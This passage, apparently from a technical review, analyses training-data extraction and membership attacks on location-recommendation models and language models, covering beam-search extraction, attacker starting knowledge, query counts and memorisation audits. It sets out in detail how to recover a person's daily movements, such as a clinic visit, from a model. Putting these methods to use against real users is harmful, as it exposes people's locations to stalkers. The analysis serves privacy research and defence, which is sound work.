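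Kouam and colleagues conclude that memorised patterns are "easy to extract". Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because a better-ranked trajectory may still rank far too low for an attacker to find it in practice.

### Why more accurate models usually leaked more

Cai and colleagues observed that attacks generally worked better on models that made better recommendations. This makes sense because the attacker uses the same probabilities as the recommender. A model that gives high probabilities to the places a user visits also gives the user's real sequences a low log-perplexity.

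Small differences in accuracy can have large effects because the attack has to get several steps right. GETNext was about twice as accurate on Foursquare as on Gowalla (34% against 16%). Over three steps, that advantage would make the attack 9.6 times as successful on Foursquare, and the observed factor was 8.6. The match is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts factors of 4.6 for LSTPM and 14 for the RNN, while the observed factors were about 3 and 30.

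All three models were more accurate on Foursquare and leaked more sequences there. But Foursquare users also had more than twice as many check-ins each, which gave the models more opportunity to learn individual habits. The extra data per user could have raised both accuracy and leakage.

Predictable users may also contribute to the link. TrajExtract worked better on people who had visited fewer different places. Cai and colleagues explain that the model has fewer options for such users, so it is less uncertain about their next step. That would help both the recommender and the attacker.

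Within a single dataset, the link between accuracy and leakage is weaker. On Foursquare, LSTPM and the RNN were almost equally accurate, but the attack recovered more than twice as many sequences from the RNN. LSTPM, however, leaked favourite places more than either of the other models on both datasets, possibly because it summarises each user's long-term preferences. That would help it predict a favourite place but not necessarily reproduce the sequence from a particular day.

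The researchers noticed a similar exception in their membership attacks, which sometimes worked better on the RNN than on the more advanced models. They suggest that GETNext and LSTPM make better use of the check-in times, which the attacker doesn't know. Not knowing those times could also have made TrajExtract less effective against LSTPM, though it evidently didn't protect GETNext.

Evidence from individual users also supports the link. Atrey and colleagues compared each personalised model's accuracy with the attack's success on it, and found a strong correlation of 0.80 for buildings but only 0.08 for access points. They treat a p-value of 0.029 as significant and one of 0.031 as insignificant, which makes their significance tests hard to interpret, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

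Kouam and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Across their three datasets, the more strongly a model had memorised a trajectory, the less accurate it tended to be on similar trajectories it hadn't seen. In the Shenzhen data, Graph-Flashback was the least accurate of the seven models, predicting the next location correctly only 32% of the time, but it showed the strongest memorisation. When each training trajectory was ranked by likelihood among comparable unseen ones, it came in the top 5% on average for Graph-Flashback, compared with the top 28% for the most accurate model, a version of DeepMove with 93% accuracy.

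Cai and colleagues count every training sequence that the attack recovers, including those that a good model could have predicted from general habits. Kouam and colleagues' audit removes much of the effect of good prediction through a comparison with unseen trajectories. An accurate model can therefore reveal many ordinary commutes while showing little memorisation in the audit.

Accuracy doesn't determine memorisation either. LSTPM showed the weakest memorisation of the seven models in the Shenzhen data, although it was the second least accurate. TrajExtract also recovered the fewest Foursquare sequences from it. The datasets are too different for this to prove much, but it suggests that a model's design affects how many sequences it leaks, and that a company might be able to reduce the risk without giving up accuracy.

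## How much does a wider beam help?

A wider beam keeps more partial sequences at each step, so it is less likely to discard the real one early. It also requires more queries and returns a longer list of guesses. The available tests suggest that a beam of 10 or 20 finds most of what a much wider beam would find, but the most detailed tests were run on text, and their results may not fully apply to sequences of places.

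### When is a sequence certain to survive?

A beam of width β can't discard a sequence with a total probability of 1/β or more, because at most β partial sequences of any one length can be that likely. The table applies this limit to a day with one known place and three unknown ones, assuming all three steps have the same probability.

| Beam width | Sequence probability needed for certain survival | Probability per step | Queries |
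|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 58% | 11 |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 21 |
| 20 | 5% | 37% | 41 |
| 50 | 2% | 27% | 101 |
| 100 | 1% | 22% | 201 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 2,001 |

The steps can have different probabilities. For example, a day with two steps at 90% and one at 3% has a total probability of 2.4%, so a beam of 50 is certain to keep it.

Halving the probability needed per step takes a beam eight times as wide, and long sequences are harder still. Over two days of half-hourly locations, or 96 steps, the beam of five that Kouam and colleagues used is guaranteed to keep the real continuation only if the model gives each step an average probability of more than 98%. At 90% per step, the beam would have to hold about 25,000 sequences. Such high averages are more plausible than they seem, since a model may be almost certain of the many repeated locations.

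Cooper and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, in which any probability above 1/(β + 1) is enough. They also stress that less likely sequences can survive, and most of the text their own search recovers has a probability below the threshold. In the earlier worked example, a beam of two found the memorised day even though its probability was 32.4%, just under the one-third that would guarantee its recovery.

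To check whether a wider beam could produce a better first guess, the attacker can record the highest probability among the partial sequences that the search discards. If the best complete sequence has a higher probability, no discarded sequence could have led to a more likely one. In the worked example, the beam discarded nothing above 17.5%, so the memorised day was certainly the most likely. In the altered version, the beam discarded place B at 20% and then found no complete day above 7%, so the attacker would have reason to go back to B or try a wider beam.

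### Six beam widths on Foursquare

Cai and colleagues ran TrajExtract on the New York Foursquare data with beams of 1, 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100, and measured how often a real training sequence appeared among the top one, three and five results. They conclude that a beam of 10 is enough for a high success rate. Their chart supports this broad conclusion, but it doesn't give exact values, so the gain from each increase in width is hard to estimate precisely.

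How the search begins helps explain why a small beam does well. In the first round, every candidate extends the same starting place, so the beam keeps the model's β best predictions for the next place. In ordinary use on these data, GETNext's top ten predictions included the right place 71% of the time, while its first prediction was right 34% of the time. A beam of 10 should therefore keep the right second place about twice as often as greedy search does. This estimate is rough because the attacker doesn't know the real check-in times. In later rounds, extensions of different partial sequences also compete for the same slots in the beam.

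An attacker with a limited number of queries may have little reason to widen the beam beyond 10, and could use the remaining queries on other users. An insider who can query the model freely loses almost nothing by using a wider beam.

### What happened with language models

Early tests on text gave mixed results. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that a beam of 100 recovered only marginally more memorised text than greedy search. The two methods produced the same output 45% of the time. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023) used a prompt trained to extract memorised text, and found that recovery rose as the beam widened from 1 to 5. The best results came at a width of 15 for a model with 125 million parameters and at 20 for a larger model, which reproduced 61.4% of the test passages exactly.

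The benefit of a wider beam may depend on how completely the model has memorized a sequence. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) tested a training method that leaves some tokens (words or pieces of words) out of the loss, so that the model never learns a whole passage. With about one token in three left out, the model resisted extraction even with a beam of 30. With fewer left out, the beam's advantage over greedy search grew, probably because a beam can keep several alternatives through an occasional gap in what the model memorized, but not through a gap every few words.

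Cooper and colleagues provided the most detailed evidence in March 2026. They took passages of 100 tokens from a model's training data, gave the model the first 50, and searched for the other 50. Their method, top-k constrained beam search, works as follows:

1. Keep up to 20 partial continuations of the passage.
2. Extend each of them with only the 40 likeliest next tokens, and rescale those 40 probabilities so that they add up to 1.
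3. Keep the best 20 of the resulting 800 continuations, and repeat.
4. After the last token, return all 800 continuations with their probabilities.

The restriction to 40 tokens matches a common way of generating text, in which the software picks each token at random from the model's 40 most likely options. Each continuation's probability is therefore the exact chance that the model would produce it in one attempt with that setting.

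The researchers then compare the 800 continuations with the real text and add up the probabilities of those within five edits of it, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total is a lower bound on the extraction risk, which here means the chance that one attempt reproduces the passage almost word for word. Each probability is exact, but the true risk may be higher because the search may have discarded other near matches. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, and including near matches raised the lower bound to 71.6%.

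Beam search's lack of variety helps here because a beam of small variants of a memorised passage captures more of the total risk than a beam of unrelated text.

Random sampling is much less efficient than beam search. Cooper and colleagues calculate that it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, and about 100,000 to estimate that probability reliably. By the same arithmetic, if a four-place day has a probability of 5%, an attacker who samples random days from the model's scores must sample 59 days for a 95% chance of seeing it, which could take 119 queries. A beam of 20 is certain to keep that day and uses 41 queries.

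### How many more passages did the beam find?

The main test used 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an openly available language model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows the share of passages that each method recovered.

| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Constrained beam search, width 20 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

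Beam search found 2.3 times as many exact matches as greedy search, and 1.6 times as many matches when near matches were included. It also found more than twice as many exact matches on the two smaller OLMo 2 models. Both methods found almost nothing on text from after the training cutoff.

But the two methods count success differently. Greedy search produces only one output, which has to match. Beam search succeeds if the matches among its 800 candidates have a combined probability of at least 0.1%, so the model would produce one of them at least once in a thousand attempts on average. Part of the beam's advantage therefore comes from an easier test. This may also help explain why the 2022 study, which judged a beam by its final output, found so little improvement.

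The researchers also measured how much the beam of 20 missed. They already had the real text, so they could calculate its probability directly, without a search. On the largest model, this method found exact matches for 1.61% of passages, while the beam found 1.42%, or 88% as many. On the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, the beam found 80% and 85% as many. Small rounding differences between the two calculations account for some of the gap. Even an unlimited beam could therefore have added only about 19 exact matches per 10,000 passages on the largest model, by this definition of success.

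Cooper and colleagues also varied the beam width, using 6,152 overlapping passages from *Winnie the Pooh* and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest, widening the beam from 20 to 40 increased exact matches from 658 to 665. Matches within five edits rose from 962 to 988, or from 15.6% to 16.1% of the passages. The wider beam produced at most three more matches on the 13-billion-parameter model and one more on the smallest. Running time nearly doubled, so the researchers kept a width of 20.

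This test probably understates how much a wider beam would help an attacker. The search it used compares candidates with the real text and drops any that can no longer finish within five edits of it, which leaves more room in the beam for promising ones. An attacker doesn't have the real text, so wrong candidates stay in the beam and can push out the right one. The test also didn't include any beam narrower than 20, so it can't show how much of the benefit a beam of 5 or 10 would provide.

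### What a wider beam can't fix

A search ranks sequences only by the probabilities the model gives them. If the user went to a clinic once and the model barely learned it, the real day may have a probability of one in 100,000, and tens of thousands of other days could be likelier. A wide enough beam would include the real day, but near the bottom of a very long list. Even if the real day had a probability of 0.1%, high enough that a beam of 1,000 is certain to include it, it could still rank last.

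A wider beam can even make the attacker's first guess worse. Suppose a narrow beam discards a false day that has a probability of 6% and returns the real day, which has a probability of 4%. A wider beam may keep the false day and rank it first, so the search finds a more probable sequence but the attacker's top answer is wrong.

The attacker must also choose among the results. Against GETNext on Foursquare, Cai and colleagues' success rate rose from 7.7% with one guess to 15.7% with three, but only to 20.1% with five. If each successful list of five contained one real sequence, only 4% of all the guesses would be right, compared with 7.7% for an attacker who used only the first guess.

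The probabilities give the attacker some help in choosing among candidates, since one at 30% is usually a better guess than one at 1%. They also show how much the search has left out. If the fifty candidates have a combined probability of 40%, the model assigns the other 60% to days that aren't in the list. But a wider beam doesn't help the attacker choose between two candidates with similar probabilities. That requires other information, such as a receipt or a photograph that places the user somewhere that day.

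Cooper and colleagues don't face this problem, because they check every candidate against the original text. Their rates measure how much memorised text someone can extract from a model if they can recognise it. Cai and colleagues' rates for three or five guesses also assume someone who can recognise the right answer. An attacker who can't would recover less from the same search.

### Which results apply to places?

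The survival guarantee applies unchanged to places. It depends only on probabilities adding up to 1, so it holds for shops, films or songs as well as for words. Greedy search should also have the same weakness with places as with words.

The finding that a beam of 20 is wide enough is less certain to transfer. A 50-token passage with a total probability of 0.1% needs an average probability of about 87% per token, and Cooper and colleagues show that at least 41 of its 50 tokens must be the model's first choice. Such a passage stays near the top of the ranking at almost every step, so a modest beam rarely drops it. A sequence of three places reaches the same total probability with only 10% for each place, and none of them has to be the model's first choice. At every step, a user's real day can therefore compete with many other sequences of similar probability, and a beam of 20 may drop it more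 easily.

Location models may also make less confident predictions. Kouam and colleagues describe the models in their audit as "far from highly optimized", and accuracy fell on datasets where visits were spread more evenly over many places. When a model spreads its probability over more places, more partial sequences compete for places in the beam. Widening the beam might then recover more real sequences than it did in the *Winnie the Pooh* test, but those sequences would also be harder to pick out from the final list.

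The near-match results don't transfer directly. The reference copy of one passage from *Gatsby* had "whe" instead of "when". Llama 2 70B corrected the error, so the exact reference text had no measurable probability, while the near matches had a combined probability of 86%. Counting those near matches as leaks makes sense because the meaning is the same. Five edits are only a tenth of a 50-token passage, but they are more than enough to replace all three unknown places in TrajExtract's default task, and even one edit can change a clinic to a gym.

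For places, it would make more sense to add up the probabilities of candidates that reveal the same sensitive fact. Suppose the beam returns three versions of user 417's day that all include the clinic but end at the flats, the gym and a supermarket, with probabilities of 6%, 3% and 2%. The model then gives a probability of at least 11% to a day that includes the clinic because, by Cooper and colleagues' reasoning, any versions the search missed could only raise the total. The similar candidates that make a list of complete days repetitive would then help the attacker, who may care about the clinic and not about where the user went afterwards.

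## What must the attacker know at the start?

To start TrajExtract's search, the attacker must supply a user ID that the model accepts, one place the user visited, a time and a target length. The attacker can guess the time and length settings. Cai and colleagues assume the attacker already knows the ID and the place, which are facts about the target.

### A user ID

An insider who holds the model probably also has the list of users it covers. A business partner is in a weaker position, even if the company's interface accepts user IDs, because the IDs may be pseudonyms that mean nothing outside the company. The partner could then recover a day of activity for "user 417" without knowing who that is.

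An attacker who knows two consecutive places a person visited might be able to work out that person's ID. The attacker would enter the first place under every ID and look for one where the model gives the second place an unusually high probability. The New York Foursquare data has 1,070 users, so this would take 1,070 queries. A common pair of places, such as a station and the coffee shop next to it, would fit many users. Nobody appears to have tested this method on these models.

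A user ID doesn't help the attacker against some recommenders. Two of the seven models that Kouam and colleagues audited in 2026 have no separate vector for each user. One of them, a Markov model, uses only the last two locations, so it makes the same prediction for everyone who has just visited the same two places. Against such a model, the attacker has to single out the target through the places in the query, and one place is unlikely to be enough.

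### A place the user visited

This is the easiest fact to obtain about someone the attacker knows. A colleague knows where the target works, and a neighbour knows where they live. On a check-in service, the target may have posted the visit publicly, which would also give the attacker the time.

Ideally, the place the attacker knows should be the first one in a day's trajectory. GETNext learned to predict user 417's trip to the flats from an input that listed the coffee shop, the office and the clinic. An attacker who saw the user only at the clinic would start the query there, and that query wouldn't match any training input from that day. The model might still predict the flats, but probably with less confidence. TrajExtract also searches only forwards, so it can't recover the earlier visits to the coffee shop and the office. That would take a backward method like the one Atrey and colleagues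 used on campus buildings.

An attacker who has never seen the target can get a starting place from the model itself. Cai and colleagues suggest two of their other attacks for this. LocExtract looks for the user's most visited place and needs only the user's ID. LocMIA tests whether a particular user-place pair was in the training data. It requires a dataset similar to the victim's, on which the attacker trains 64 models with the pair and 64 without it. That is a lot of work to find one starting place, but Cai and colleagues found that LocMIA works best on places that few users visited. It might therefore supply a small clinic, while LocExtract would be more likely to supply an office or a home.

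### How LocExtract finds a favourite place

LocExtract queries the model about the target user from 50 random places, with the time always set to noon, and ranks places by their average scores. Each reply reflects both the user's habits and the place in the query. If that place is a museum in Brooklyn, for example, the model may give nearby cafés higher scores. Averaging over the 50 queries weakens these local influences and leaves the places that the model associates with the user, whose ID is the same in every query. The attacker can skip softmax here, because adding a constant to every score in one reply doesn't change the order of the averages.

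The idea came from the ten-user pilot, in which 32.5% of queries returned a favourite place that made up 18.7% of the data. In the full experiment on Foursquare, the first answer was right for 33.0% of GETNext's users, and the top five included the right place for 64.9%.

Cai and colleagues also tried a cruder way of combining the replies, called hard voting, in which each query casts one vote for its highest-scoring place. With one guess, it did as well as averaging:

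| Data | Method | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 5 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare | Hard voting | 32.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| Foursquare | Averaging | 32.6% | 56.3% | 65.0% |
| Gowalla | Hard voting | 27.6% | 40.1% | 46.2% |
| Gowalla | Averaging | 27.7% | 41.6% | 48.5% |

Hard voting needs only the first recommendation from each reply, so hiding the service's scores would give little protection against an attacker who wants a single best guess at a user's favourite place.

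The researchers looked for traits that made some users more vulnerable to LocExtract, such as having few check-ins or visiting few different places, but found no meaningful pattern. An attacker therefore has no obvious way to tell for which users the first answer is reliable.

### What happens if the first place is wrong?

Cai and colleagues call LocExtract a stepping stone to TrajExtract, but they report each attack's success rate separately. TrajExtract's rates apply when the attacker starts from a correct place. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often an attacker could succeed with only an ID.

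For GETNext on Foursquare, LocExtract's first guess is right 33.0% of the time and TrajExtract's is right 7.7% of the time, so both would be right about 2.5% of the time. Running a separate search from each of LocExtract's top five places would raise the estimate to 0.649 × 0.201 = 13%, but it would take 555 queries per user and leave the attacker with 25 candidate sequences to choose from. For LSTPM, the estimate with five guesses at each stage is only 6.7%, even though LocExtract works better on that model.

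The real rates could be higher or lower, because the calculation treats the two attacks as independent and assumes that a user's most visited place is as good a starting point as any other. That place might begin many trajectories, or it might be a home that the user checks in to only at the end of the day. A wrong answer from LocExtract may also be useful, because it could still be a place the user visited, such as their second most visited.

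An attacker who gives TrajExtract the wrong starting place can't tell from the log-perplexity, which adds up only the steps after that place. Suppose the attacker tries both a gym that user 417 never visited and the coffee shop where the user's day began. If the best sequence from the gym totals 1.2 and the best from the coffee shop totals 1.6, the attacker would prefer the gym because its total is lower, even though the totals only measure how confidently the model continues from each place.

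The pilot suggests that such confident continuations from false starts are common, since GETNext often recommended a user's favourite place even when started from a random place. Even after a false start, the rest of the sequence may be partly true. A search from the gym could return "gym, office, clinic, flats", where the last three places come from the user's real day. Cai and colleagues' success measure would count this as a failure, but the attacker would have learned that the user went to the clinic.

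A second known place would help to catch these errors. If the attacker knows that the user went from the coffee shop to the office, the model should give the office a reasonable probability after the coffee shop. A very low probability would suggest a wrong ID, a wrong time or a visit that was never in the training data. The second place also shortens the search, because with a beam of 50, finding two unknown places takes 51 queries, compared with 101 for three.

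### Guessing the time

TrajExtract sets the time of every visit to noon because the attacker rarely knows the real times. A query for user 417's day therefore lists the coffee shop, the office and the clinic all at noon.

Cai and colleagues ran both extraction attacks with times spread across the day to see how much the choice of time matters. On Foursquare, success rose from midnight to a peak at noon and then fell. They conclude from both datasets that midday and late afternoon work best, because people usually check in then. The model has more examples from those times, so its predictions are more accurate.

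Noon is therefore a good default for an attack on many users, but it may be a poor choice for a particular target. If someone works nights or visits a bar only after 22:00, a query at noon may steer the model towards their daytime places. An attacker looking for a home address might do better with an evening query, although the model would have learned from fewer check-ins at that hour.

The attacker could also try several different time values. LocMIA tries ten evenly spaced values and keeps the one that gives the target place the highest average confidence. Cai and colleagues found that using more values generally improved LocMIA's results. Five runs of TrajExtract, each with a different time value, would take 505 queries in total with a beam of 50. Cai and colleagues didn't report testing this, or testing an attacker who knows the real time of the first visit.

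### Choosing a length

The attacker doesn't know how many places the user visited that day. If the attacker asks for four places and the user visited three, the search adds a fourth that doesn't belong. This would happen often with the default length of four, because the average Foursquare trajectory was shorter.

One search can cover several sequence lengths. To build sequences of five places, TrajExtract first builds sequences of two, three and four, and after each round the beam holds the best ones it has found at that length. An attacker who saves them gets all four lists from the 151 queries that the longest search needs with a beam of 50. It is hard to tell which list to trust, though, because the total scores always favour shorter sequences.

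Cai and colleagues tested lengths from two to five on both datasets and found that the attack succeeded more often on shorter sequences. They say this is because the known starting place has less influence on the later predictions and each additional step is another chance to make a mistake.

The second effect is large even without the first. Suppose the search has a 70% chance of recovering each place, given that it has all the earlier ones right. It would recover one unknown place 70% of the time, all of three unknown places 34% of the time (0.7³), and all of seven 8% of the time (0.7⁷). If the starting place also loses influence along the way, the chance per step falls and these figures are lower.

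GETNext's result on Foursquare was worse than this example. A success rate of 7.7% over three steps corresponds to an average of about 43% per step. At that rate, an attacker would recover seven unknown places about once in 400 attempts. This is a rough extrapolation, because the researchers stopped at five places and some steps are much easier than others.

An attacker who knows more of the sequence at the start has less left to learn but is more likely to recover all of it. By the same arithmetic, at 43% per step, an attacker who already knows the first two of four places would recover the other two about 18% of the time, while one who knows only the first would recover the other three 7.7% of the time.

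### Knowing the first hours of a trajectory

In their 2026 audit, Kouam and colleagues gave one simulated attacker the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a 72-hour trajectory. Because the trajectories follow a fixed half-hourly grid, this attacker doesn't have to guess times or decide how many places to look for.

If each trajectory starts at midnight, the shortest prefix contains little more than the user's home, partly because the researchers filled any gaps between 23:00 and 6:00 with that location. A 12-hour prefix would usually add the morning commute and the workplace, and a 24-hour prefix would add the evening.

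Kouam and colleagues turn the rank of the real continuation into a score by taking its logarithm:

prefix score = log₁₀(rank of the real continuation)

A score of 0 means first place and a score of 3 means 1,000th, so a lower score means the trajectory is easier to recover.

A longer prefix should improve the score because it gives the model more information about the person and leaves fewer locations to recover (96 after a 24-hour prefix, compared with 132 after a 6-hour one). Having fewer locations to recover would help even if the extra information didn't improve the individual predictions. If the model gave every correct location a probability of 98% with either prefix, the whole continuation would have a probability of 14% after the 24-hour prefix and 7% after the 6-hour one.

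The researchers give no figures for the effect of a longer prefix. They say only that trajectories the model had memorised more strongly tended to be easier to recover at all three prefix lengths, so it is unclear whether an attacker gains much by following someone for a whole day instead of a morning.

The choice of model may also limit the benefit. They ran the test on their simplest neural network, which takes 24 hours of locations as its input. If that window moves forward with the search, the known locations drop out of it. For an attacker who starts with a 24-hour prefix, the input would consist entirely of the search's guesses by the start of the third day. Cai and colleagues described a milder form of this fading influence. Another model in the audit uses the full 72 hours and might preserve the attacker's advantage for longer, but the extraction tests didn't include it.

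### Knowing only the home

The other simulated attacker knows where a person lives and wants to find out where they work. This is realistic because many people know a colleague's or former partner's address but not their movements. The attacker doesn't need the exact address, since the data are too coarse to record it.

The attacker builds an artificial morning in which the person stays at home from midnight to 6:00. A beam search then finds the five likeliest paths for the commute. For each path, the researchers check how highly the model ranks the true workplace at every half-hour of the working day, and they average the results:

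anchor score = average rank of the true workplace over 5 paths and 18 half-hour steps

The best possible score is 1, which means the model ranked the workplace first at every step on every path. As with the prefix score, a lower score means easier recovery, but this score is an ordinary average without a logarithm.

Averaging the ranks makes the measure sensitive to a single bad path. Suppose the workplace ranks first on four paths and 500th on the fifth. An attacker who took the most common answer across the five paths would find it, but the average rank is about 101, which suggests that the workplace is safe. The average is less likely to make a safe workplace look exposed, because a low average requires good ranks on nearly every path.

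The assumption that people are at home until 6:00 suits regular commuters but is wrong for night workers. The researchers' gap-filling also makes it look more accurate than it would in raw data. They similarly filled missing working hours with the person's most frequent daytime location, which makes the workplace easier to predict too. Their filter accepted days with up to 30% of the half-hours missing, so filled entries could be a substantial part of some trajectories.

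### Two descriptions of the same tests

The main text and Appendix D of *Secrets Everywhere* describe these tests differently. For the prefix test, the main text describes a tree search "weighted" by perplexity and reports the number of greedy attempts needed to find the real continuation. The appendix describes a beam search of width five and reports the continuation's rank. The two measures would agree if an attempt means trying the next most likely continuation, but the main text doesn't define an attempt.

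Neither description explains how a beam of five could produce a large rank. The search ends with five continuations, so if the real one isn't among them, its rank is unknown. Ranking every possible continuation is infeasible, since even the smallest dataset has 965 locations and the shortest search has 96 steps. The researchers may have counted discarded candidates or used an estimate. Without that detail, readers can't reliably convert a prefix score into the number of guesses or queries a real attacker would need.

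The differences in the home-to-work test are smaller. The working day is 9:00 to 17:00 in the main text and 10:00 to 18:00 in the appendix, while the formula averages over nine hours. A one-hour difference is unlikely to change the result much for people with ordinary office hours.

### Where memorisation made little difference

The link between memorisation and ease of recovery was clearest in Shanghai. It was weakest in the home-to-work test on Shenzhen and on YJMob100K, a set of phone GPS traces from a Japanese city. In those tests, strongly and weakly memorised trajectories sometimes had nearly indistinguishable scores. Kouam and colleagues conclude that memorisation is an important but not the only influence on recovery.

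One possible explanation is how predictable people were in each dataset. The target model predicted the next location correctly 90% of the time in Shenzhen, 73% in Shanghai and 18% in YJMob100K. In Shenzhen, the model may rank many workplaces highly just because people's movements are so regular. In YJMob100K, it may predict so poorly that a workplace ranks low even when the model has memorised something about the person. Shanghai lies between these extremes, so memorisation could affect the rankings more there.

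If that is right, the attacker's starting knowledge also matters most for moderately predictable users. If a person spends every weekday in the same two places, anyone who knows where they live can infer most of their pattern, but someone who rarely repeats a journey may remain hard to follow even after a full day of observation. The published results can't confirm this because they don't compare the same users' scores with different amounts of prior knowledge.

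## Does a recovered sequence show that the model memorised it?

A recovered sequence can match the training data without the model having memorised it. Suppose the attack returns "station, coffee shop, office tower, station" for a user who did make that trip. If hundreds of people who work in the tower make the same trip, a model trained without this user's trip could return the same sequence. People's movements are regular enough for this to happen often. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis of phone records in which 93% of movements were potentially predictable.

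The user may suffer the same harm whether the model memorised their trips or inferred them from other people's, since a stalker could use either to wait at the right station. But the right defence depends on the cause. If the model memorised user 417's visit to the clinic, the company could delete that visit and retrain the model. Deleting one person's ordinary commute would change very little, because the model would still predict it from other people's trips. To protect that commute, the company would have to restrict who can query the model about individuals, or what it returns.

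### Exposure

A sequence can have a low log-perplexity because the model memorised it or because it is predictable anyway. Carlini and colleagues point out that any good language model should give "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. They therefore measure memorisation by comparing a training sequence with similar sequences that were not in the training data.

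They add a canary, which is an artificial sentence with a random part, to the training data and rank it by likelihood among all the versions they could have added instead. If R is the set of possible versions, then:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

A canary that ranks 4th among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of log₂(1,024) − log₂(4) = 10 − 2 = 8 bits. Only one candidate in 256 (2⁸) is at least as likely under the model. Guessing in the order of the model's ranking would find the canary in four attempts, compared with about 512 on average for random guessing. With 1,024 candidates, exposure ranges from 0 bits for last place to 10 bits for first. If the model had learned nothing about the canary, all ranks would be equally likely and the median exposure would be 1 bit.

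Because the canary is random, learning it doesn't help the model predict anything else, so general skill can't explain a high exposure. But a canary with clearly raised exposure can still be hard to extract. In tests on Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, a canary that appeared 10,000 times in the training data ranked above all but roughly one in a thousand alternatives. Its exposure was about 10, far too low for extraction.

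### Why exposure suits movement data poorly

Kouam and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for movement data, where the sensitive sequences are the ones the model is supposed to learn from. A high likelihood may therefore reflect good prediction. Carlini and colleagues had already noted that memorising a canary might be desirable if the canary were a useful phrase.

It is also hard to choose alternatives to compare with a real journey. A researcher can easily list every nine-digit number, but a random list of places would have someone jumping across the city every half-hour. Any competent model would rank a real journey above those, even if it had never seen that journey. Every trajectory is also sensitive, so a single score for the whole model is a poor measure of the risk to each user.

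To test the canary method, Kouam and colleagues added one trajectory of random places to the training data and ranked it among 10,000 others. The canary's score did not reliably predict the scores of real users' trajectories. For LSTPM, it fell near the low end of those scores, while for two other models it was well above most of them. A company that runs only a canary test could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk to its users.

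### Comparing a trajectory with similar ones

Kouam and colleagues instead compare each training trajectory with a reference set of unseen trajectories that share some general pattern with it. The pattern is what they think a model should learn, and anything more specific counts as memorisation. They use three kinds of comparison:

- The **location** test keeps the distance and direction of every move but ignores where it happened, so it compares someone who stayed at home for three days with people who stayed put elsewhere.
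- The **anchor-pair** test keeps a person's home or workplace and the usual commuting distance. It looks for a learned link between a particular home and a particular workplace.
- The **segment** test changes only a four-hour window, filling it with the same user's movements from another day, the same places in a different order, or a single place throughout.

For the location and anchor-pair tests, the researchers sort the trajectories into 2,000 clusters. They train the model on the most central trajectory in each cluster and use the others as references. If a cluster is too small, they add trajectories from neighbouring clusters until the set reaches 100. The largest reference set has 144,891 trajectories. The segment test uses 300 altered versions of each trajectory.

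They then calculate exposure and two further measures:

preference = rank / number of references

magnitude = L(training trajectory) − average L(references)

Here L is the negative log-perplexity, so a higher L means a more likely trajectory. A rank of 4 among 1,024 gives a preference of about 0.004. Low preferences suggest memorisation, and the average would be about 0.5 if training on a trajectory made no difference.

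Preference and exposure contain the same information, since exposure is −log₂(preference). The researchers introduced preference because reference sets vary in size, which they say makes exposure impossible to compare between users. But small reference sets limit both measures. With 100 references, preference can't fall below 0.01 and exposure can't exceed 6.6 bits, however strongly the model has memorised the trajectory.

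Magnitude adds information, but a few very unlikely references can distort it. Suppose four references have L values of −10, −10, −10 and −100, which average −32.5. A training trajectory with an L of −20 then has a magnitude of +12.5, even though three of the four references are more likely.

### What the audit found

Kouam and colleagues applied these tests to their Shenzhen, Shanghai and YJMob100K data. The table gives the location test results for LSTM-simple, their basic recurrent network, including the median rank that corresponds to each median exposure.

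| Dataset | Places | Trajectories ranked in the most favoured tenth | Median exposure | Equivalent median rank | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 965 | 67% | 4.19 | top 5.5% | 99.4% |
| Shanghai | 2,939 | 21.8% | 1.79 | top 29% | 87.1% |
| YJMob100K | 30,785 | 88.9% | 5.64 | top 2% | 99.95% |

If training had no effect and the references were well matched, about 10% of trajectories would rank in the top tenth. All three datasets exceed that, but Shanghai by a much smaller margin. Shanghai's 87.1% for positive magnitude suggests more memorisation than its ranks do, probably because some very unlikely references lower the average.

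The result also depends on the test. For the same model in Shenzhen, 80% of trajectories had preference scores below 0.2 in the location test. Scores in the anchor-pair test were more evenly spread. Most scores in the segment test were between 0.6 and 1, so the altered versions in that test were usually more likely than the real trajectory.

The signs of memorisation nearly disappear in the segment test, the only test that keeps the user and most of the places the same. This may be partly because a person who stays in one place for four hours is very easy to predict. But it also suggests that the strong location results may depend more on which places a trajectory contains than on their exact order. Some segments still reached an exposure above 5, mainly in the early morning and late evening.

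The researchers then compared seven model variants on the Shenzhen data, including the simple Markov model and two versions of DeepMove, which uses an attention mechanism to find repeated patterns in a user's history. The scores are averages from the location test.

| Model | Next-place accuracy | Exposure | Preference | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-Flashback | 32.0% | 5.07 | 0.05 | 469 |
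| LSTM-long | 90.0% | 4.57 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| LSTM-simple | 89.7% | 4.31 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| DeepMove, pooled history | 92.4% | 3.02 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Markov | 91.3% | 2.82 | 0.25 | 2.97 |
| DeepMove, local attention | 92.7% | 2.49 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| LSTPM | 86.5% | 2.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

LSTM-long is the same kind of network as LSTM-simple but takes 72 hours of history instead of 24. Its slightly higher exposure suggests that a longer input may increase memorisation.

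### When does a high rank count as evidence?

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set out what a claim of memorisation needs. Their paper, from July 2026, is about language models, but its test works with any score. The researcher scores the sequence in question and N control sequences that weren't in the training data, then calculates:

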